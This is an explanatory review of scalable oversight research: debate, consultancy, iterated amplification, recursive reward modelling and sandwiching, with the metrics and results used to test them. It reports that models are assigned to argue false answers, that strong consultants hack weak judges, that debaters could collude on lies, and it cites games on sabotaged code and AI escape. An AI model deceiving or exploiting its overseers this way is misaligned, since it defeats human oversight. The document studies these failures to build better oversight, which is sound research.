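# Which tasks debate and other scalable oversight protocols have been tested on

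## What are debate, recursive reward modelling and the related protocols?

Scalable oversight means supervising an AI system on work that the supervisor cannot reliably judge unaided. The best-known proposals are debate, iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling, all from 2018. Each uses AI systems to help a person, or a weaker model standing in for a person, supervise a stronger model. Most experiments on them use questions whose answers the researchers already know, because they need those answers to check the supervisor's judgments.

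Developers train models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the first model is trained to produce outputs that the second scores highly. This works as long as the raters can tell good outputs from bad ones. Suppose someone asks for a hundred-page report on whether quantitative easing, the large-scale buying of bonds by central banks, achieved its purpose. If the report cites four hundred papers and relies on a statistical model the reader doesn't know, the reader can tell whether the prose is clear, but not whether the conclusion is right. Michael (2024) gives a similar example in a talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, where people who don't understand the science in a long report can't give the feedback that would make it more correct. If they rate it anyway, Michael, Mahdi and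 colleagues (2023) expect in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that training will produce models that sound truthful without necessarily being so.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by how hard they are for a person to supervise. A person can demonstrate some tasks, such as picking up a block with a robot arm. Other tasks are too hard to demonstrate but easy to judge, such as a simulated robot's backflip. In the hardest tasks, a person cannot judge the work even with an explanation, because it may contain a flaw too subtle to notice. A second AI system could point out flaws, but its criticism may be wrong, and so may the reply to that criticism. In debate, the systems keep responding to each other until they reach a claim that a person can check.

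### Debate

Debate is a game between two AI debaters, usually called Alice and Bob, with a human judge. Both debaters see the question and state their answers, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, following an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." Training rewards each debater for winning, and one debater's gain is the other's loss.

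Irving and colleagues give a 100-page summary on quantitative easing as an example of an answer too long to show the judge. The debaters instead reveal small parts of it as they argue, so the judge never reads the whole report. Alice might claim in her report that the bond purchases lowered mortgage rates. Bob objects that rates began to fall three months before the purchases. Alice replies that the central bank had already announced its plans in a speech by then. The dispute now depends on the date of that speech, which the judge can look up.

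One thread is evidence about the whole report because Bob chose it. If the report had a worse flaw elsewhere, a strong opponent would have attacked that instead. Irving and colleagues compare this with the board game Go, where the best opening move depends on an enormous tree of possible games, yet one game between two strong players is evidence about the tree, and a novice can count the score at the end. For the same reason, Bob needs to break only one of Alice's arguments. Competitive debates between people follow the opposite convention, and speakers are penalised for leaving points unanswered.

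In the mathematical version of debate, the judge is a fast algorithm H, meaning that its running time grows polynomially with the length of the question q. Alone, H can settle only the questions it can compute directly. With one helper, Alice, who supplies a piece of evidence x, it can settle questions of the form ∃x H(q, x), which asks whether some x makes H return "true". These are the NP problems, whose solutions are easy to check even when they are hard to find. If an opponent can answer x with any y, the form becomes ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), and Alice wins if she has a statement x that makes H return "true" whatever the reply. Each further turn adds a quantifier. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, optimal play settles every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

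For example, suppose Alice claims to know how many primes there are below 2^40 (about a trillion). She must also give the count for each half of the range. If her total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong, and Bob points to that half. Alice splits it again, and after forty splits they are arguing about a single number. The judge only has to do some addition and test whether that number is prime. If Alice's original total was correct, Bob has no winning reply.

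Irving and colleagues present this as an analogy. It assumes that the judge never errs and that Bob can always find the false half, which may not hold in real debates. For example, Bob could not identify a false half in an obfuscated argument, which is a long argument known to contain a flaw that neither debater can locate.

When the judge is human, debate depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that holds, a debater does best by telling the truth as convincingly as possible, and self-play (training one model on both sides of the game) may lead the model to do so. Irving and colleagues treat whether the claim holds in a given setting as an empirical question, and they list reasons it could fail. A judge may hold a false belief so firmly that no reply changes it, and rewarding debaters for being convincing may reward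 deception. They respond to the second worry by noting that the opponent gains from exposing deception. They keep the game zero-sum to preserve this incentive, because if training rewarded both debaters for seeming honest, the two could collude on lies that agree with each other.

In Irving and colleagues' 2018 proposal, both debaters choose what to defend, so neither has to lie. Most later experiments assign the sides instead. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) uses questions with one right and one wrong option and assigns one option to each debater. In each round, both debaters write at the same time, seeing only the earlier rounds. After three rounds, the judge reads the transcript and picks an answer. Assigning sides guarantees a disagreement and makes the judge easy to score. Irving and colleagues also assigned the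 roles of honest player and liar in their own small experiment, reasoning that if the honest player beats every liar, honesty is the best strategy. However, such a test cannot show which answer a model would have chosen to defend.

Two other formats give debaters some choice over what they argue. In the open debate format of *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024), one debater argues for the answer it would have given anyway and the other has to oppose it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) gives both models a choice. A proposer writes a solution and argues for it, a critic says whether it agrees and argues for that verdict, and the judge rules on the solution. If the critic agrees, both can win.

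### Consultancy and open consultancy

Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy, a version of debate with only one debater, to test whether the second debater adds anything. The judge sees a question and two possible answers. The consultant, who is an AI system or a human expert, argues for a randomly chosen answer, which is wrong half the time. The judge and consultant take turns, and the judge may ask anything and decides when to stop. The consultant may write twice as much per turn as a single debater, so the amount of argument per round is the same in both protocols.

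Michael and colleagues intended consultancy as a worst-case version of RLHF. In both, one person hears from one expert who may be unreliable, but the consultant is deliberately dishonest in half the cases, whereas a model trained by RLHF might mislead only occasionally. Kenton and colleagues wrote in 2024 that consultancy was probably a weak baseline in their own comparison, because it forces its only speaker to defend the wrong answer half the time.

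Open consultancy removes the handicap by letting the consultant choose the answer. Kenton and colleagues derived their open consultancy results from ordinary consultancy sessions, keeping only those in which the assigned answer matched the one the model gave when asked directly. Elasky and colleagues have the proposer write a solution and defend it with no critic present, so that any difference from their debates comes from the critic. Open consultancy is also the closest of these formats to ordinary chatbot use. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that someone deciding whether to accept a chatbot's answer is in the same position as a consultancy judge. The chatbot has normally chosen that answer itself, as in open consultancy.

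### Iterated amplification

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes a protocol in which models don't compete. A person, H, works with several copies of a model, X. Given a hard question, H asks helpful subquestions one at a time, and a copy of X answers each. After a fixed number of subquestions, H answers the original question. Amplify^H(X) denotes H and the copies working together. X is then trained by supervised learning to give Amplify^H(X)'s answer directly.

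Then the cycle repeats. At first X answers at random, so the team is no better than H alone, and X learns only the simple answers that H can give unaided. This makes X a slightly useful assistant, so the team can handle slightly harder questions, which X then learns to answer too. The standard for a good answer comes entirely from which subquestions H asks and how H combines the replies. There is no winner or loser, and no outside measure. To save human time, a further model learns to imitate H's part and produces most of the training data.

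Christiano and colleagues give the example of comparing two designs for a city's transit system. One copy of the model X estimates costs, another identifies which groups of passengers each design serves badly, another looks for risks, and the human H weighs the replies. Each of these questions is split further, for instance by dividing cost into construction, maintenance and disruption. The finished model answers in one go, without these steps, and may reach its answer by quite different means.

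Amplification requires that a person coordinating several copies of X does better than one copy alone. Even a team that is 10% better gives X something to learn from. It is a separate question whether people can split up real problems in this way, and debate seems to have an advantage here. Amplification relies on a person to think of the right subquestions, whereas in debate an opponent looks for the weak spot and may be better at finding it than any person. But a debater has a position to defend when it answers each subquestion, unlike the copies of X, which have no stake in the result.

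### Recursive reward modelling and some smaller relatives

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposes recursive reward modelling, which repeatedly applies the method behind RLHF. In that method, a reward model learns from a user's feedback and then supplies the rewards that train an agent. The user first trains an agent, A₁, on a task simple enough to judge unaided. To train each later agent, Aₖ, the user evaluates its work with help from the previous agent, Aₖ₋₁, and these evaluations train a reward model that supplies the rewards for Aₖ.

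An assistant does a different job from the agent under evaluation. If Aₖ writes fantasy novels, the assistants summarise the plot, check the grammar and trace how the characters develop. Each of these tasks is easier than writing a novel, and easier to judge. For the report on quantitative easing, one assistant could compare the citations with the papers and another could rerun the statistics. The user would read their findings and then score the report.

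This approach assumes that for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing it. Leike and colleagues note that yes-or-no questions are an exception, since checking whether "yes" is correct takes as much work as answering. They suggest asking for an explanation too, which is usually easier to check than to produce. The exception applies to the many debate experiments that use questions with two options, where the judge's advantage has to come from the arguments.

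Leike and colleagues also leave open whether small mistakes by one agent become larger ones in the next. If someone could bound that growth, trust in the first agent would extend to each later agent, as in a proof by induction. Another weakness is that if no assistant checks some aspect of the work, training may push that aspect in an arbitrary direction. They class the scheme as a form of iterated amplification that uses reward modelling where Christiano and colleagues use supervised learning.

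In critique, a model writes criticisms of an answer, and the judge reads them before deciding. Market making, proposed in *AI safety via market making* (Hubinger, 2020), trains one model to predict what a person will finally conclude about a question, and a second to find arguments that move the person as far as possible from that prediction. The rounds continue until the prediction stops changing, and only the predicting model is put into use. Prover-verifier games train a model to write solutions that a small verifier can evaluate. The aim is to improve legibility, which is how easily a person or weaker model can follow reasoning and check it correctly.

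### Training a model and helping a judge

Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to train models. After training, the debate can stop at the second step, where the model states its answer. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), a theory paper, still defines scalable oversight as the design of training protocols.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), one model plays both proposer and critic on mathematics problems. In each role, it reasons privately before writing a visible solution or critique. A weaker judge model, which stays fixed throughout training, reads both texts and votes eight times on whether to accept the solution. If six votes accept it, the proposer's reward is 0.75 and the critic's is 0.25, and both rewards are used to update the same model. The researchers use the known answers only to measure the effects of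 training, not to set the rewards.

Most tests take much less compute. The experimenter prompts existing models to debate without training them for it, shows the transcript to a judge, and counts how often the verdict matches the known answer. Kenton and colleagues noted in 2024 that such a test is a proxy, because the theoretical guarantees cover only debaters whose training against the judge has converged. The test can overstate how well a protocol works. Developers have already trained today's models to be honest, so a prompted debater may be bad at lying, and a judge who is not fooled by it may still be fooled by a debater that has learned that judge's errors over thousands of rounds. Winning approval by exploiting the judge's errors instead of by being right is called judge hacking. The test can also understate a protocol's benefits, because a proposer trained against a critic could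 learn to produce better solutions even where the critic does little to improve the judge's verdicts.

The word "debate" is also used for an unrelated method, multi-agent debate, in which several models answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own until they reach a consensus or take a majority vote. *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (2025) describes both endings. *Debate or Vote* (2025) breaks the method into two components, pooling several answers and communication between agents. Multi-agent debate aims to get a better answer from the group and does not need a weaker judge, so its results provide little evidence about whether such a judge can supervise a stronger system.

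### What the judge lacks

An experiment on oversight needs a judge who is less able than the debaters to work out the right answer. In 2018 AI systems were weaker than people at most tasks, so Irving and colleagues suggested giving the debaters a source that the judge cannot see. In their words, this replaces "thinks better" with "knows more". This condition is called information asymmetry. In the version that Michael and colleagues used, the debaters read a science-fiction story of about 28,000 characters. The judge sees the question, two answers, the debaters' arguments, and short quotations that the software certifies as verbatim. The certification is essential because the debaters could otherwise invent their evidence, and the judge would have no way to tell who was right.

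Under capability asymmetry, the judge and debaters see the same material, but the debaters are more capable. For example, a small model might judge a larger model's arguments about a logic problem that both can read. Kenton and colleagues used such tasks in 2024 because they expected superhuman systems to surpass people in reasoning and creativity as well as in access to facts.

The judge needs different help in each case. A judge who cannot see the story benefits when a debater quotes the right passage. A judge who has the whole proof but cannot tell whether one line follows from the line before needs someone to break that step into pieces small enough to check, since quoting the line would not help. The reader of the report on quantitative easing needs both kinds of help, because they have neither read the four hundred papers nor learned the statistics.

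## How is an oversight protocol scored?

A debate about the report on quantitative easing would show researchers which side the judge believed, but not whether the judge was right. To score a protocol, researchers need tasks with known answers, even though developers who had the answers for a real task would train on them directly and wouldn't need a judge.

Needing an answer key limits which tasks can be used. Elasky and colleagues used programming problems and logic puzzles because a program can check the answers. Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, warn that protocols that do well in such experiments may not do well on tasks without a known answer. The key also usually gives only the final answer, so it doesn't show whether the judge found the step where the reasoning went wrong.

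### Sandwiching

*The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (Cotra, 2021) proposed a kind of experiment called sandwiching. Researchers pick a task at which a model is better than one group of people and worse than another. The less able group then tries, without help from the more able group, to get results from the model that match what the more able group would get. In one example, the task is translation between English and French. People fluent in both languages first train the model, which sets the target. People who barely know one of the languages then try to reach the same standard. They are in a similar position to someone supervising a superhuman model, except that an expert can grade the result.

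*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) ran the first test, in a simplified form. The participants could chat with the model but not train it, and the answer keys of two existing datasets replaced the experts. The datasets were MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions from school, university and professional exams, and QuALITY, which has questions about stories of around 5,000 words. Reading one of these stories normally takes 15 to 30 minutes, but participants had five. The model, a chat assistant with 52 billion parameters, had the full story.

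Each participant answered 100 questions with the model's help and then a different 100 alone. The table gives the share of correct answers, where guessing would give 25%.

| | MMLU | Time-limited QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, answering directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best of 20 attempts at reasoning | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Person with model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
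| Four people with model, votes weighted by confidence | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

Participants working with the model beat its best score by about 10 percentage points on both tasks, so they must have caught some of its mistakes. On MMLU, they asked the model for facts and definitions before asking for an answer, and they asked about each option as a separate true-or-false question. They came to trust its facts but not its arithmetic or long chains of reasoning. On QuALITY, they asked for quotations and searched the story for them.

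The experiment was small, with five people working on each task. Bowman and colleagues dropped one person from each group because those two scored 84% and 89% alone, above the model. Sandwiching requires participants who are less accurate than the model, but dropping these two also removed the people the model was least likely to help. The participants saw the correct answer after every question, which made the task easier and would be impossible when supervising a superhuman model. They were also overconfident. When their weighted vote reached the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right 81% of the time on MMLU and 88% on QuALITY.

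### Accuracy, F1 and the Matthews coefficient

Judge accuracy is how often the judge's verdict matches the known answer. When a judge accepts or rejects a proposed solution, there are four possible outcomes. A true positive (TP) is a correct solution that the judge accepts, and a false negative (FN) is a correct one that the judge rejects. A true negative (TN) is a wrong solution that the judge rejects, and a false positive (FP) is a wrong one that the judge accepts. With N solutions in all:

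judge accuracy = (TP + TN) / N

proposer accuracy = (TP + FN) / N

Proposer accuracy doesn't depend on the verdicts at all. It is simply the share of solutions that are correct.

Judge accuracy is a good measure when the experimenter assigns one debater to each of two answers and randomises their order, because a judge who always picks the first answer then scores 50% on average. Accuracy is a worse measure when a proposer writes its own solution, because a good proposer is usually right and a judge can score well by always agreeing. If 80 of 100 solutions are correct, a judge who accepts everything scores 80%. A judge who rejects most of the wrong solutions can score lower than that if they also reject enough of the correct ones.

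| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions accepted | 80 of 80 | 68 of 80 |
| Wrong solutions rejected | 0 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| Judge accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| F1 for correct solutions | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| F1 for wrong solutions | 0 | 0.55 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.44 | 0.71 |

The F1 score measures how well a judge identifies one class of solution, counting both the ones it misses and the ones it includes by mistake. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the scores for the two classes:

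F1 for correct solutions = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

F1 for wrong solutions = 2TN / (2TN + FP + FN)

macro-F1 = (F1 for correct solutions + F1 for wrong solutions) / 2

Elasky and colleagues report macro-F1 because judges in consultancy tend to agree with the proposer, and plain accuracy would reward that tendency. The F1 score for a single class has the same weakness. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) gives an example from R-Judge, a benchmark in which models label records of AI agents' behaviour as safe or unsafe. Labelling every record unsafe earns an F1 of 0.69, higher than the scores of five of the real models.

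In their 2026 training experiment, Kenton and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

The MCC is 1 for a perfect judge, around 0 for one who guesses, and −1 for one who is always wrong. Judge B scores 0.42. For Judge A, the formula divides zero by zero, which is usually counted as 0. Kenton and colleagues treat a falling MCC during training as the sign that a model is exploiting the judge. They chose the MCC because it uses all four counts and falls whether the judge becomes too lenient or too harsh.

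Macro-F1 and MCC both depend on how many of the solutions are correct, so they can change even when the judge doesn't. If the proposer improves until 95 of 100 solutions are right, and Judge B still accepts 85% of correct solutions and rejects 60% of wrong ones, macro-F1 falls from 0.71 to 0.59 and MCC from 0.42 to 0.26. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) criticises macro-F1 for this and recommends balanced accuracy, the average of the judge's acceptance rate for correct solutions and rejection rate for wrong ones, which stays at 72.5%. The problem matters less when two protocols are tested on the same solutions, as in Elasky and colleagues' comparison of debate with open consultancy.

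None of these measures reflects how much each kind of error harms training. As Elasky and colleagues point out, accepting a wrong solution reinforces flawed reasoning, while rejecting a correct one only withholds a reward. Two judges with the same macro-F1 could therefore have different effects on the model they train.

### How much of the gap does a protocol close?

Performance gap recovered (PGR) compares an improvement with the largest one available. Burns and colleagues introduced it in 2023 for experiments in which a strong model learns from a weaker model's labels. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives their formula:

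PGR = (weak-to-strong − weak) / (strong ceiling − weak)

"Weak" is the weaker model's own score. "Weak-to-strong" is the strong model's score after learning from the weaker model's labels, and "strong ceiling" is its score after learning from the true answers. A PGR of 0 means the strong model does no better than its supervisor, and 1 means the weak labels worked as well as the true answers. Kenton and colleagues adapted the measure in 2026, using training without a critic as the low end of the gap. They found that debate recovered 45% of the gap, or about 2 percentage points of accuracy.

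When the weak model scores close to the ceiling, a small improvement can produce a large PGR (performance gap recovered). *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) reports one pair of models for which the weak model scored 11.6% on a set of school mathematics problems and the ceiling was 12.6%. A gain of half a percentage point would recover half of that gap. If the weak model scores above the ceiling, as it sometimes does, PGR is invalid.

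The result also depends on which score is used as the floor. For Bowman and colleagues' MMLU results, with the experts' score as the ceiling, the formula gives 0.55 if the floor is the score of a person working alone and 0.40 if it is the model's best score.

### The choice of baseline

Researchers usually report a protocol's benefit as the judge's score with the protocol minus the judge's score with a simpler baseline. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues compared debate with several baselines and found a different benefit against each.

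- **Consultancy:** Debate gave higher judge accuracy on every type of task.
- **Direct answering:** Here the judge answers the question with no help. Debate did better when the debaters could see an article that was hidden from the judge, except with the weakest judge. When judge and debaters saw the same material, it gave a small benefit or none.
- **Direct answering with the article:** Judges who could read the article themselves did better than judges who watched a debate about it.
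- **Open consultancy:** On the tasks with a hidden article, judges were more accurate in open consultancy than in open debate.

Much of the difference between the two kinds of consultancy comes from how often the consultant is right. In ordinary consultancy, the consultant defends the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believes the consultant would score 50%. In open consultancy, the consultant chooses which answer to defend. It chose correctly 88% of the time on the hidden-article tasks, so the same judge would score 88%. A judge who checks the consultant's arguments can easily beat 50%, but may be unable to beat 88% if they sometimes reject a correct answer.

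It is more useful to look separately at the questions where the stronger model chose the wrong answer. Kenton and colleagues found that judges in open consultancy usually accepted these wrong answers, while judges in open debate rejected them much more often. But the debate judges also rejected more of the model's correct answers.

Direct answering has a different problem, because it gives the judge a different job, such as writing a program instead of checking someone else's. Elasky and colleagues therefore use direct answering only to measure how hard a task is. Their simplest baseline for judging shows the judge the problem and the proposed solution, without arguments from either side. Any improvement over that baseline must come from the arguments.

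### Does the protocol reward honesty?

Sudhir and colleagues argue that judge accuracy is the wrong target for a protocol meant for training. They imagine a protocol called OpenTrust, in which a model picks an answer and the judge always believes it. When they let Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose which answer to defend on school mathematics problems, it chose the correct one more than 90% of the time. OpenTrust would therefore give very high judge accuracy, even though it involves no oversight and would reward a model in training as much for lying as for telling the truth.

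They propose measuring that incentive directly. The experimenter runs the protocol twice on each question, telling the model to argue for the true answer in one run and the false answer in the other. The agent score difference (ASD) compares how far the judge believes it each time:

ASD = log p(true) − log p(false)

Here p(true) is the probability that the judge assigns to the true answer after the model has argued for it, and p(false) is the probability that the judge assigns to the false answer after the model has argued for that one. If they are 0.8 and 0.6, the ASD is about 0.29, so the model scores slightly higher when it argues for the true answer. Under OpenTrust both are 1 and the ASD is 0. In a debate between identical debaters who write at the same time, the two runs produce the same transcript, so p(false) is 1 − p(true) and the ASD gives the same information as the judge's score.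 Judge accuracy is therefore a reasonable measure for that kind of debate, but not for the consultancy that researchers compare it with.

Sudhir and colleagues tried this on 100 school mathematics problems with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, using a variant of the ASD with a maximum of 2. The four versions of debate scored between 1.37 and 1.42, while consultancy scored between 0.28 and 0.37. A judge who heard no arguments scored 1.24, and one who read a single one-sided argument, without asking questions, scored 1.23. Most of debate's lead over consultancy therefore comes from consultancy scoring far below the unaided judge. Sudhir and colleagues suspect that questioning the consultant made this judge easier to manipulate.

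The ASD has the advantage of not depending on which answer today's models would choose to defend. However, like other tests with prompted models, it can make a protocol look too good if the models are bad at lying. It is also an average, and Sudhir and colleagues suggest that future work also look at the worst cases, since a single piece of vulnerable code that gets past the judge could cause serious harm.

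### What happens as the gap in ability grows?

A score for one judge and one pair of debaters doesn't show how the protocol would work with much stronger debaters. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, treat oversight as a game between a Guard, who supervises, and a Houdini, who tries to get past the Guard. They give each model an Elo rating in each role, as in chess. If the Guard's rating is G and the Houdini's is H:

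probability that the Guard wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

Equal ratings give 50%. A Guard rated 400 points below its opponent wins one game in eleven.

They then relate these ratings to a model's general ability, measured by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on people's preferences. They expect a curve with three parts. Below some level of general ability, a model cannot play the game, so its game rating is flat. Above that level, the game rating rises in a straight line, then flattens again once the model plays as well as the game allows. The slope of the middle part shows how much extra general ability helps in each role.

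In the debate game, the debaters are the Houdinis and the judge is the Guard. Two debaters argue for opposite answers over three rounds, and the judge picks a side without seeing any source article. On TruthfulQA, a dataset that tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, more capable judges had higher ratings, but more capable debaters had about the same ratings as weaker ones. The debater result is plausible, since more capable debaters argue both the true and the false side more persuasively. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, ratings were mostly flat for judges too. Each dataset supplied only 20 questions.

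Engels and colleagues use the fitted lines to estimate the success of nested oversight, in which a trusted model supervises a somewhat stronger one, which supervises a stronger one still. Every step has to succeed, so they multiply the probabilities and look for the number of steps that gives the highest chance of success. With a gap of 400 points in general ability, they estimate a 51.7% chance of success for debate and between 9.4% and 13.5% for their other three games: finding a hidden killer, detecting sabotaged code and containing an AI system that is trying to escape.

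Debate's large lead is misleading, because a judge who tosses a coin wins half of all debates, whereas a random player almost never wins the other games. The estimate for debate is only 1.7 percentage points better than chance. It is also an extrapolation, because it is for a 400-point gap in general ratings, and the models in the study ranged only from 1103 to 1377.

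## Does debate help a judge who cannot see the evidence?

Most early experiments on debate used information asymmetry, meaning that only the debaters could see an image or a story, and they chose which parts to reveal. Judges usually did better with debate than with consultancy. But the debaters gave the judge evidence as well as arguments, and several experiments suggest that most of the benefit came from the evidence.

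### Debating a picture one pixel at a time

Irving and colleagues ran the first of these experiments in 2018, using images instead of language. The images came from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The judge was a small neural network they had trained to recognise a digit from a few randomly chosen pixels of the pen stroke. It named the right digit 59.4% of the time from six pixels and 48.2% of the time from four.

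Both debaters saw the whole image. One argued for the true digit and the other for a false one, and they took turns revealing pixels to the judge. Neither could misreport a pixel, but the debater arguing for the false digit could choose pixels that fit it. A search program played both sides, and before each move it tried ten thousand continuations and checked what the judge would conclude.

| Pixels revealed | Random pixels | Debate, liar can change its digit | Debate, liar commits to a digit |
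|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The commitment matters a great deal because a liar who hasn't committed can adapt its story as the pixels appear, and wins if the judge settles on any wrong digit. In the games with a commitment, Irving and colleagues counted an image as a win for honesty only if the honest debater could beat all nine possible lies, so limiting each game to two digits did not make the judge's task much easier. Most of the lies that still worked involved 8s and 9s. A 5, for example, can pass for an 8 because debaters could reveal only pixels with ink in them, so the honest debater could not point to a blank spot where an 8 would have a line.

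Irving and colleagues also built a version for people, in which two debaters discuss a photograph of a cat or a dog that the judge can't see. Each debater may reveal one pixel per game. They played it informally and found it very hard to lie. If Alice says a certain spot is green, Bob can reveal that pixel to show the judge if she is lying. If he doesn't reveal it, the judge can believe her.

The digit experiment compared debate only with random pixels, so it could not show whether the judge needed a second debater. In 2026, researchers repeated it and added open consultancy as a comparison. They divided each image into 36 cells and let the judge see four. In open consultancy, one agent named what the image showed and chose all four cells. In debate, a second agent chose two of the four and tried to lower the judge's confidence in the first agent's answer. The six image sets covered three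 subjects (digits, clothes, and animals and vehicles), each in an original and a statistically altered version.

The researchers also varied how hard the agents optimised. At full strength, an agent made the best choice available. At lower settings, it picked at random from its best options, and at zero from all 58,905 possible sets of four cells. The zero-strength agent still had to name an answer, so it named the one the judge would favour on average across all those sets.

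The first judge had learned only from random cells, and stronger consultants gave worse answers against it. Proposer accuracy fell by 3.1 to 22.8 percentage points from zero to full strength. The cause was judge hacking, in which a strong consultant finds a rare set of cells that makes the judge confident in a wrong answer, then gives that answer. Debate was much more stable, and at full strength it beat consultancy on all six sets, by 4.8 to 22.9 points. However, debate at its best beat the zero-strength agent by at most 2.9 points, so the opponent mainly helped by stopping the first agent from exploiting the judge.

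The researchers then trained judges on the cells each protocol produced. On the original digits, with a judge that could see the first agent's answer, open consultancy reached 94.4% and the best of six versions of debate reached 94.1%. These judges mostly accepted the first agent's answer, but rated it lower when the cells contradicted it. The agents in this experiment could not argue, and a few random cells of an image are already informative, whereas a few random lines of a book would rarely answer a question about it. The result is still reason to check how easily the judge in any debate experiment can be fooled, because a gullible judge makes consultancy look worse.

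### The QuALITY stories

The early language experiments mostly used *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), a dataset of questions about stories that Bowman and colleagues also used in their sandwiching test. People who had read the whole passage wrote and checked the questions. Annotators working under a time limit could answer only half of them, so skimming and searching for keywords often fail.

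Debate researchers made the task even harder. They generally chose questions that most readers got wrong after 45 seconds with the story but that readers with unlimited time got right. They also cut the four answers to two, the correct one and the wrong one readers had found most tempting. Most of the passages are old science-fiction stories, so people can't answer from general knowledge. When Michael and colleagues asked judges for their opinion before a debate, the judges gave each answer a probability between 45% and 55% in 91% of cases.

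### 2022: two null results

The first QuALITY experiment on debate did not completely hide the story from the judges. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 writers to read the stories and argue for one answer in up to 500 characters, supported by one to three short extracts. Writers earned a bonus for each judge who chose the answer they had defended, which was 10 cents if the answer was correct and 50 cents if it was wrong.

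The judges were 194 online workers, who had 90 seconds per question. Some saw only the story, some also saw the extracts for both answers, and some saw the extracts and the arguments. They were most accurate with the extracts and no arguments. About half of the questions had a wrong answer that had tempted both hurried and unhurried readers. On these, accuracy was 68.0% with the story alone, 73.3% with extracts, and 71.7% with extracts and arguments. The order was the same on the other questions. In a survey afterwards, nearly a quarter of the workers said they mistrusted the arguments and ignored them.

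Neither writer had seen the other's argument, so the team next tested whether replies would help. For *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired ten writers to attack the existing arguments. One question is about the main concern of an alien ship. The correct answer is that it wants to deliver its passengers unharmed to its masters, and the wrong answer replaces the masters with bounty hunters. The writer defending the wrong answer quotes the ship's worry about damaged passengers and suggests that bounty hunters would want them unharmed. The reply is that the story never mentions bounty hunters.

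This time the judges were the better 16 of a group of 32. They had up to five minutes for each judgment and could abstain. They chose the correct answer 74.8% of the time without arguments, 72.8% with arguments, and 72.2% after reading the replies. None of these differences was statistically significant. Bad writing probably doesn't explain why the arguments didn't help, because two people rated a sample of them and the average was above 7 out of 10.

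### 2023: skilled debaters and a hidden story

Michael and colleagues hid all of the story from the judges except the certified quotations. Nineteen people served as both debaters and judges, twelve of them from New York University's debate team. Debaters could write up to 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotation. Judges decided when to end the debate and lost a small part of their score for each extra round.

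Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, a narrowly significant difference (p = 0.04, from 154 debates and 96 consultancies). Michael and colleagues put the highest achievable score at about 92.5%, because some questions were ambiguous or wrong. Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds against 4.0 for consultancies. The consultancies began four months after the debates, with a partly different group of people.

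Consultants revealed 5.8% of the story in quotes on average, while the two debaters together revealed 3.5%. Michael and colleagues suggest that a judge has no reason to take a consultant's word, whereas a claim in a debate becomes more credible if the opponent can't refute it. The same reasoning applied to the unspent pixel in the game with cats and dogs. Consultants could also leave out evidence that hurt their case. In 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from a dishonest consultant.

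Michael and colleagues also tried GPT-4 in place of the human experts, and debate's advantage over consultancy disappeared. Judges were right 78% of the time with debate and 80% with consultancy. GPT-4 used less than half as many new quotations as the human experts, and its defenses of wrong answers were less convincing. Judges were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant defended the wrong answer, compared with 74% when it defended the right one and 60% when a human consultant defended the wrong one. Because judges already rejected most of GPT-4's false arguments, an opponent had little to correct.

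Later that year, *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (Radhakrishnan, 2023) used models as both debater and judge, starting from versions of Claude 2. Earlier attempts at Anthropic had failed because models did not engage with their opponents over several rounds. Radhakrishnan therefore had the debater write one argument for each answer, without seeing the argument for the other. Software marked which quotations were real. Radhakrishnan used reinforcement learning to train the debater to persuade the judge, and trained the judge on the correct answers.

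On 500 questions kept out of training, judge accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7% during the judge's training. A judge who saw only the question and the two answers scored about 67%, so the arguments and quotations added about 6 points before training and 11 after it. Stronger debaters did not clearly make the judge more accurate. Radhakrishnan's experiment did not include consultancy, so it doesn't show whether a single adviser would have helped as much.

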